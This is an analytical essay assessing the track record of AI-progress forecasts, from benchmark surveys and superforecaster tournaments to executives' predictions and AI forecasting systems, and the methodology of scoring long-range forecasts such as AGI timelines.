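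The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. The best score before it was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked a little too optimistic. Any single date is therefore weak evidence, but the forecasters were wrong about more than the date. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%, four years later. Steinhardt had been surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected more than 50% by mid-2025. Barnett (2021) put a similar question to the forecasting site Metaculus in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the answer at the start of 2025 was 94.8%.

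Steinhardt did better when he made his own forecasts. In July 2022 he published probabilities for benchmark scores in June 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. In the reasoning he published, he named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that developers would train their larger models on more data.

Metaculus ran a broader tournament, commissioned in 2019 and funded by Open Philanthropy, with questions about AI from six months to more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), an analysis for Open Philanthropy, found that these forecasters too had underestimated progress on benchmarks. At the time of the analysis, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

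### Experts, superforecasters and the Olympiad

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters debated human extinction and also answered short-term questions. Bridget Williams counts 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

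| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, with 35 points out of 42.

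Both groups did almost equally badly on the Olympiad under the Brier rule, with penalties of 0.95 (0.977²) for the superforecasters and 0.84 (0.914²) for the experts. But the experts had given the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. The logarithmic rule separates the groups more clearly, with penalties of 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. The difference could also change a decision, since a precaution justified only when the chance is above 5% would have been worth taking on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'.

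An event like this can change a person's view of two forecasters a good deal if it happens, but only slightly if it doesn't. Suppose Farid had thought the experts' figure and the superforecasters' figure equally likely to be right. After the gold medal, he should give the experts' figure a 79% chance (8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3)). If no AI had won gold by then, he should have moved to just 52% in favour of the superforecasters. The 79% only compares the two groups with each other. A forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten the experts by more than the experts beat the superforecasters.

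Farid would be wrong to multiply the four ratios in the table as if they were independent, because the four results all came from the same improvement in language models, as did the early milestones in the surveys of researchers. Multiplying them would give about 65, which would make him 98% sure of the experts.

The climate questions give another reason to be careful about the experts' lead on AI, which may partly come from a habit of expecting one's own field to move quickly. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which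 brought their forecasts closer to the outcome for AI but further from it for climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, where nearly everything changed. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

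Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so the results don't show whom to believe about extinction.

### Forecasts for 2025 and after

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media, and Epoch AI analysed their answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The participants were mostly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than AI researchers in general do. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how often these ranges contained the answer.

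| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
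| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

For the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. No more than about 150 people gave a range for any one question, and they were probably the more careful forecasters.

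The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on the benchmark from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made after it were about 10% too high, so the combined median was almost right. Epoch's analyst says he had expected well over 50%. Participants who thought HLMI would come by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were no more accurate.

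Among the benchmarks, participants' forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, a hacking test. Some participants had reasoned that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because they would make their models look dangerous. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did.

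The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast of 2050 quoted earlier, is a more representative group. It has 339 experts, and members of the public also answer its monthly questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. According to Todd, the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026.

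However, the test had changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If many of those errors were in the answers, no system could have scored 94% on the old version, and the corrections would explain part of the gap between the experts' forecasts and the result.

Scores on a coding benchmark passed the panel's forecasts even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader of its article cautioned that the test had only fifteen problems, so 33% means that GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three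 different problems. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the jump from 7% to 33% sounds larger than it was.

The panel's forecast about a Millennium Prize problem will score too well, largely because the question's deadline was so distant. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came about a year after the forecast, so the Brier penalty is only 0.16. But if an expert thought the event equally likely in each year that it had not yet happened, a 60% chance by 2040 means only about a 6% chance in the first year.

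Todd, who sits on the panel, gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He had also wrongly expected scores to rise in equal steps. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every period, it reaches 64% after five periods, but someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and keeps adding two points will expect 12%. Progress on a very hard test therefore looks negligible until shortly before the test is nearly solved.

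Some panellists have since changed their minds. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important a technology AI would be by 2040. On the scale it used, 8 is "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average, which started lower, had risen about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

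In the panel's first survey, the average expert also gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI in 2030 would be little better than in 2025, and 23% to a "rapid" one. AI progress in the first year has counted against the slow scenario. The question asked panellists to predict which scenario the panel would choose in 2030, and the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised its wording.

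### Forecasters who grade themselves

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 and scored them in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026). The predictions covered five areas: playing games, designing games, making videos, organising events and mathematics. In each area, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance.

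AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game in about fifty hours of play, and several systems had got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. She thought a third, making a simple visual novel, was probably within reach. Among the harder tasks, she counted writing a paper for a top mathematics journal as "beaten in spirit", because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though it might still explain its proofs badly. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for a hundred guests.

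Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But the number of successes fits her probabilities quite well. She gave five tasks an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implies about five successes by December, and on her fairly generous count there were four by mid-August.

She left much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done. When she asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler clips, such as fish swimming around. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

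Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When these leaders promised something within six months, he thought, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. His own forecasts were too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He had also given only a 7% chance to a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027.

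Todd has a stake in this verdict because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics told him he had fallen for company hype. But he reports his misses as well as his successes, and he took most of the other groups' forecasts from a panel he doesn't run. A bigger weakness is that several of his measures are test scores, which rose together as the same models improved, so they provide fewer separate tests of the forecasters than they seem to. In another self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later at about 75%.

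### Predictions that expected too much

Other scorekeepers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Todd's. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly round-up, found that most of the predictions it graded had overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website, counts only one of five settled forecasts as a success, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The results differ mainly because of who made the predictions. The panels asked all their participants the same questions, whereas these lists collect striking public statements, and people who make striking statements about next year's AI tend to expect a lot from it. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges this.

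Forecasters in the surveys also occasionally predicted too much progress. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. Participants had argued that companies train their models to do well on this benchmark and that scores usually climb fast once they pass 50%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and can't fully explain why the score fell short. The error was only about seven points, but raising every forecast slightly would have made it larger.

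Geoffrey Hinton's error was larger. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", and AI Forecast Ledger gives 2021 as the deadline for his forecast. Hospitals were still training radiologists in 2026. Following his advice would have worsened a shortage of doctors, a harm that an overestimate on SWE-bench would not cause.

Elon Musk said in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk predicted a digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", that year or, failing that, "next year for sure", which sets the deadline at the end of 2026.

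A prediction can also get the date wrong and still be more useful than a prediction that nothing would happen. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier penalty is 0.36. It happened about nine months after his deadline, decades before the median AI researcher had expected. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, who thinks Schmidt was one of the few people who anticipated it.

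The most disputed case is a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that he told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, which put the deadline at September 2025. He added that within a year AI might be "writing essentially all of the code."

Six months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade him. Claude gave him an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI produced about 40% of all code and at most 25% of the code that companies put into use. In October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction was probably untrue even if Amodei had meant only his own company. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris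 Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction in March, a year after Amodei made it. The post was meant to mock the prediction but concluded, without offering a measurement, that 90% of all new code might well come from AI by then.

So Amodei missed his deadline, perhaps by only a few months if Cherny's figure is right and Anthropic's code is what counts. Nobody has a good figure for the world's code as a whole, and Amodei never specified how to count it. Daring Fireball adds that much AI-written code belongs to software that nobody would have written otherwise. If a company's programmers keep writing 100,000 lines a year while AI adds 900,000 lines for new projects, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of theirs. The prediction could therefore come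 true without having the effect on programmers' jobs that most people took it to imply.

Amodei views his own record fairly favourably. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced over three years about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of two years is large over a period of three. Anthropic also predicts that "powerful AI" will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, which AI now does, and write extremely good novels. Redwood Research quotes this definition in explaining why it doubts the date.

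### Revenue, work and the economy

Forecasts of AI's capabilities need to be scored separately from forecasts of its economic effects, because someone can be right about one and wrong about the other. Participants in the 2025 survey were close on most test scores, but revenue was nearly twice their median forecast, even though they thought AI might transform the world within a few years. Part of the reason is that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But even if revenue had tripled in a year from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, it would have reached only $19 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Participants also expected concern about technology among Americans to rise about fivefold, but it rose by only about half.

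Revenue continued to exceed forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out to be too high.

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated AI use at work, though they may have overestimated how fast it would grow. Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the panel had seen a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who went from 2% to 4% were predicting that use would double, whereas a rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is only about 40%.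 The low starting value may therefore explain why their forecasts were too low. Since 5.7% is within the later range for the starting value, it is hard to be sure of any growth rate.

Adoption has been much faster in mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians, unlike staff at most hospitals or banks, can start using a chatbot without permission.

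That difference is central to "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that AI will spread through the economy at about the speed of earlier general technologies such as electricity, because organisations take a long time to change how they work, however quickly the models improve. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes their forecast that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". This is a forecast even though people often read the essay as a criticism of forecasting. It gives a rough date but no probability, and it doesn't define "transformative", so it has some of the same defects as "AGI 2027".

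So far the forecast has held up. Todd, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how soon AI might transform the world, says there has been no large effect on GDP or employment. Hiring shows some signs of change. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with at most a year of experience made up 15% of new recruits in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute put the share at about 7% in late 2025. Some of its panellists attributed the fall to AI and others to the wider economy. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040.

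But Narayanan and Kapoor can't claim much credit yet, because their opponents made the same prediction for these years. In 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". Matthew Barnett, who ran the Metaculus question on MATH, predicted that *AI 2027* would look about right until 2029, but that US growth would not exceed 15% in any year before 2030. Suppose the slow view implied a 99% chance of no large economic effect by the end of 2026 and the fast view implied 90%. Then the absence of such an effect favours the slow view by a factor of 1.1, compared with the factor of 3.7 by which the Olympiad medal favoured the experts.

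Revenue may provide a better test soon. AI companies' revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, small enough to fit either view. If it tripled every year from July 2026, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or several per cent of world output. Few people would call that normal for a technology that barely had customers in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore implies that growth must slow sharply before the end of the decade.

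## Does skill at short-range forecasting carry over to long-range claims?

People who want to know when AGI will arrive often ask someone with a good forecasting record. Suppose Greta has been accurate on questions about the coming year, and she now gives AGI a 60% chance by 2036. Her record supports that number only if it contains enough resolved questions to distinguish skill from luck, if that skill carries over from one-year to ten-year forecasts, and if her evidence about AGI is roughly as informative as her evidence about next year's events.

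### How long a record has to be

Suppose Greta gives an 80% chance to each of a series of events, and only 65% of them happen. That is serious overconfidence, but ten questions won't reveal it. A calibrated forecaster would expect eight of the ten events to happen, Greta would get six or seven, and luck easily covers the difference. The number of independent questions needed to expose her is about

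((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.8 − 0.65))² ≈ 62.

The 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly judging a calibrated forecaster to be miscalibrated at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting that Greta is miscalibrated. If 75% of her events happened instead of 65%, the test would need more than 500 questions.

Questions about AI are correlated, because one improvement in language models can settle many of them at once. If every pair of *n* questions has a correlation of *r*, together they provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.1, sixty questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million are equivalent to fewer than ten. If AI questions are that closely correlated, Greta could answer any number of them without revealing her overconfidence. Questions about elections, epidemics and wheat prices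 would reveal it sooner, but they would be a weaker test of whether she understands AI.

A forecast of whether AGI will arrive by a given date can be tested only once. Suppose Greta gives it a 60% chance by 2036, Hugo gives it 30%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If AGI arrives by then, the observer should become 67% confident that Greta was right (60 / (60 + 30)). If it doesn't, the observer should become 64% confident that Hugo was right (70 / (70 + 40)). In either case, the observer would still have good reason to doubt which of them was the better forecaster. Before the deadline, the question can resolve only as a yes, so scoring such questions early favours people who gave high probabilities.

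### What the tournaments measured

Both sides of this argument cite Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which scored political experts mostly on questions that resolved within five years. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a rule that extrapolated past frequencies when forecasting changes of leader, government policy and economic indicators. Some readers concluded that expert accuracy falls to chance after about five years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and that the book's "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Accuracy declined towards chance over that period, but by less than he had expected.

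The Good Judgment Project, the later tournament that identified the superforecasters, provides even less evidence about forecasts over decades, since most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a forum copy of Muehlhauser's article, reproduces his note on the few longer ones. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the likelier side. Superforecasters did much better, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but results at about one year are weak evidence about accuracy at ten.

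A commenter on the forum copy adds that the format of the questions can create an apparent decline in accuracy. Suppose a region has a 0.2% chance of a large earthquake each day, and the question is whether one will happen within a year. The right answer is 52% at the start, but falls to about 6% if eleven months pass without one. The forecaster becomes much more confident only because less time is left, not because they have learned anything about earthquakes. "AGI by 2036" has the same format, so Greta's forecasts will probably look better as 2036 approaches, whether or not she understands AI any better.

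Older long-range predictions could in principle provide the missing evidence, but Muehlhauser found little he could learn from them. Most had no probabilities and no simple rule to compare them with, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved in the best-known exercises ever went back to check the results. Many were also too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, the same kind of question people now ask about AGI.

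Forecasting websites have better records, but over short periods. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a study from Rethink Priorities, found very little public data on forecasts of more than a year, partly because forecasters want quick feedback. On both Metaculus and a smaller site, PredictionBook, people overestimated the chance that events would happen, and the bias seemed to grow with the time to resolution. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, used data from the same two sites and found that forecasts on a given question became more accurate as its resolution approached. Questions with longer horizons were not clearly harder than others, which may be because people write different kinds of long-range question, and some of them are easy. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions with forecasts from five years before resolution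 that could be scored.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups about events up to 25 years ahead. The last of these questions came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered forty questions about border changes and secessions. The scores in the table combine all three horizons.

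| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 45% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists' Brier score was about 0.02 at five years and 0.05 at 25 years. Someone who always predicted no change would have scored a worse 0.12 at 25 years, so the specialists clearly had some predictive skill. Muehlhauser quotes an earlier remark by Tetlock that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". There is now some evidence that people can, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance of succeeding,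 and they warn against sweeping conclusions from such small groups.

The results also give some support to trusting short-range records. The nuclear specialists kept their early advantage over 25 years, while the border specialists had no significant advantage overall. But the results cover only two subjects, and the horizons were shorter in practice than they sound. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, a year after the second round of forecasts, and that one event counts as a success at 5, 10 and 25 years. North Korea's declaration came 18 years after the first round, the longest gap in the data, and only four of the forecasters in that round were specialists.

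Knowledge of a subject carried over to long-range forecasts of nuclear proliferation. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away from doing so. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answering a few questions may be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. The engineering was already well understood, since several countries had built a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues think border changes may have been harder to forecast because political science offers no equally firm principles. AGI resembles nuclear weapons in that companies are openly trying to build it, but nobody has built it before and no one can list the remaining steps, so a good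 general forecasting record is probably less useful for AGI than it was for Pakistan's nuclear programme.

Forecasters with a better short-range record may still make much the same long-range forecasts as everyone else. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, though they would have scored worse if someone had. But for the next hundred years the specialists' average was 40% and the others' was 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between the two forecasts.

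### Habits that work over a year

Expecting things to stay the same is a useful habit in short-range forecasting. Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Suppose a change has a 3% chance of happening each year. Someone who gives it a 0% chance has an expected Brier penalty of only 0.03 on a one-year question. Over 25 years, the chance of the change is 1 − 0.97^25, or 53%, and the same forecast's expected penalty is 0.53. A long record of success on one-year questions could therefore come from a habit that fails badly over decades.

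When most people in the 25-year study gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, they usually raised the figure for 10 and 25 years by less than a constant risk would imply. The nuclear specialists came closest to compounding the risk correctly. Some of the others may have expected the risk to fall over time, which would also explain their answers.

Other parts of short-range skill seem more likely to carry over. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters were more intelligent and open-minded than the rest, knew more about politics, and benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. All of this should help with a question about 2036. They also spent more time updating their forecasts, which helps less when someone has to act now on a predicted date for AGI. And in the Existential Risk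 Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, despite their general skill, underestimated AI progress by more than experts did, and short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risks.

### Ways to test a long-range forecaster sooner

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and suggest events that should make people reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. A milestone is most useful when forecasters disagree about it. If Greta gives the software milestone a 90% chance by 2028 and Hugo gives it 20%, reaching it by then would favour her by a factor of 4.5, more than reaching AGI by 2036 would. But Hugo could fairly reply that he was wrong about software and still right about AGI, because AGI requires much more.

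Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps agree beforehand how far each result should change their minds. For example, a forecaster might commit to raising their probability of AGI from 30% to 45% if AI reaches a specified milestone. Reviewers would then grade each side on whether it kept its commitments. This would stop people from explaining away results, but only concern for their reputations would make them comply, and the 45% is itself a guess about AGI that no milestone can test.

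Conditional questions can show why people disagree, or that they agree for different reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving ten years and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. The other puts those chances at 90% and 20%. Both would give an 18% chance that the government survives and gets nuclear weapons, so only the separate questions would show that they disagree about both parts. If the condition never comes true, nobody can score the forecast that depends on it.

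A conditional forecast can also mislead people who want to know the effect of a policy. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments would cap the size of AI training runs in 60% of the fast cases but 10% of the slow ones. Without a cap, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. A cap lowers these chances to 40% and 4%. The correct conditional forecasts are then 35% with a cap and 19% without one. The cap makes AGI less likely in both cases, but a minister who compared the two forecasts would think it nearly doubled the chance. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argues that no wording can fix this problem for conditional markets. He suggests asking an AI forecaster directly about the policy's effect, but nobody could grade the answer.

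Another idea is to pay forecasters for predicting each other's answers, which avoids the wait for the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan et al., 2023) proposes such a market. A forecaster who earns more when her answer is close to that of a later, better-informed forecaster has a reason to report what she knows. But the method can't catch an error that everyone shares. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated the 2022 score on the MATH benchmark, and anyone who predicted it correctly would have done poorly under this scheme.

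The payoff of a bet for money depends on what happens, but a long bet ties up the money. Suppose a ticket pays $1 at the end of 2036 if AGI has arrived by then. Greta thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will arrive by then, but if she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, she should pay no more than 37 cents for the ticket today. Someone who read her price as a probability would think she put the chance at only 37%. Her price may also reflect an expectation that AGI will change what money is worth to her, or doubt that the other side will be able to pay.

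### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, and by mid-2026 the best of them were close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one system, reported accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates others automatically from data such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had reached that level. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

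The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for how difficult the questions were where the two sides answered different ones. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the people in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters usually work in teams and update theirs. These differences are real, although the company has a commercial interest in the result.

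Its other objection, that AI systems may mostly be copying market prices, matters more for AGI. ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price on the platform questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had reliably beaten the price. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so this doesn't show that people are better. But a system that mostly follows the market can do well on next month's interest rates, where many informed people have money at stake, whereas for AGI it would be copying a price that nobody has been able to check.

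In Metaculus's tournament for early 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' answers from the AI systems. The questions were typically about events a few months away at most, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20 points behind. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

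The AI systems have clearly improved, but 99 questions are too few to show that the two teams are equal. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many questions. AI systems also did well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, where de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that they held five of the top ten places in August, including first. He works with Preseen, which makes one of the leading systems, and he compares such results to exhibition matches.

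None of these contests tests forecasts over a decade. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the benchmark's longer-range questions, which depend more on judgement, had yet to resolve in early 2026. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The first gave a probability of 7% and the second 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement could reflect shared evidence and reasoning, and nobody will know for years whether they were right. The first system also wrote that halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its forecast depended partly on when transformative AI arrives.

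Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, which people in his movement are working for. The systems put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range in which they are reliable, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views. He may be right, but neither he nor his critics can show where that range ends without long-range forecasts that have resolved.

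AI systems might eventually become much better than people at long-range forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that the date of AGI may depend less on luck than the result of a sports match does, so a forecaster who really understood intelligence and economics could know most of the answer. But in geopolitics, Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. A contest on predicting next quarter's car deliveries can't show whether a system understands AI well enough to forecast AGI.

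A better test would use a model trained only on text written before 1997. People could immediately score its answers to Tetlock's questions and to thousands of others about the following 25 years. Ordinary models are trained on text about what happened in those years, so the test wouldn't be fair for them. Even a model that passed would have shown skill only on kinds of events that had already happened when somebody wrote the questions.

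## Detailed models and scenarios: Biological Anchors and AI 2027

Forecasters with no record on long-range questions can still publish their reasoning so that others can check each part. Ajeya Cotra did this in *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combined calculations with a month-by-month story. Enough time has passed to compare many of their assumptions with what happened.

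### How Biological Anchors produces a date

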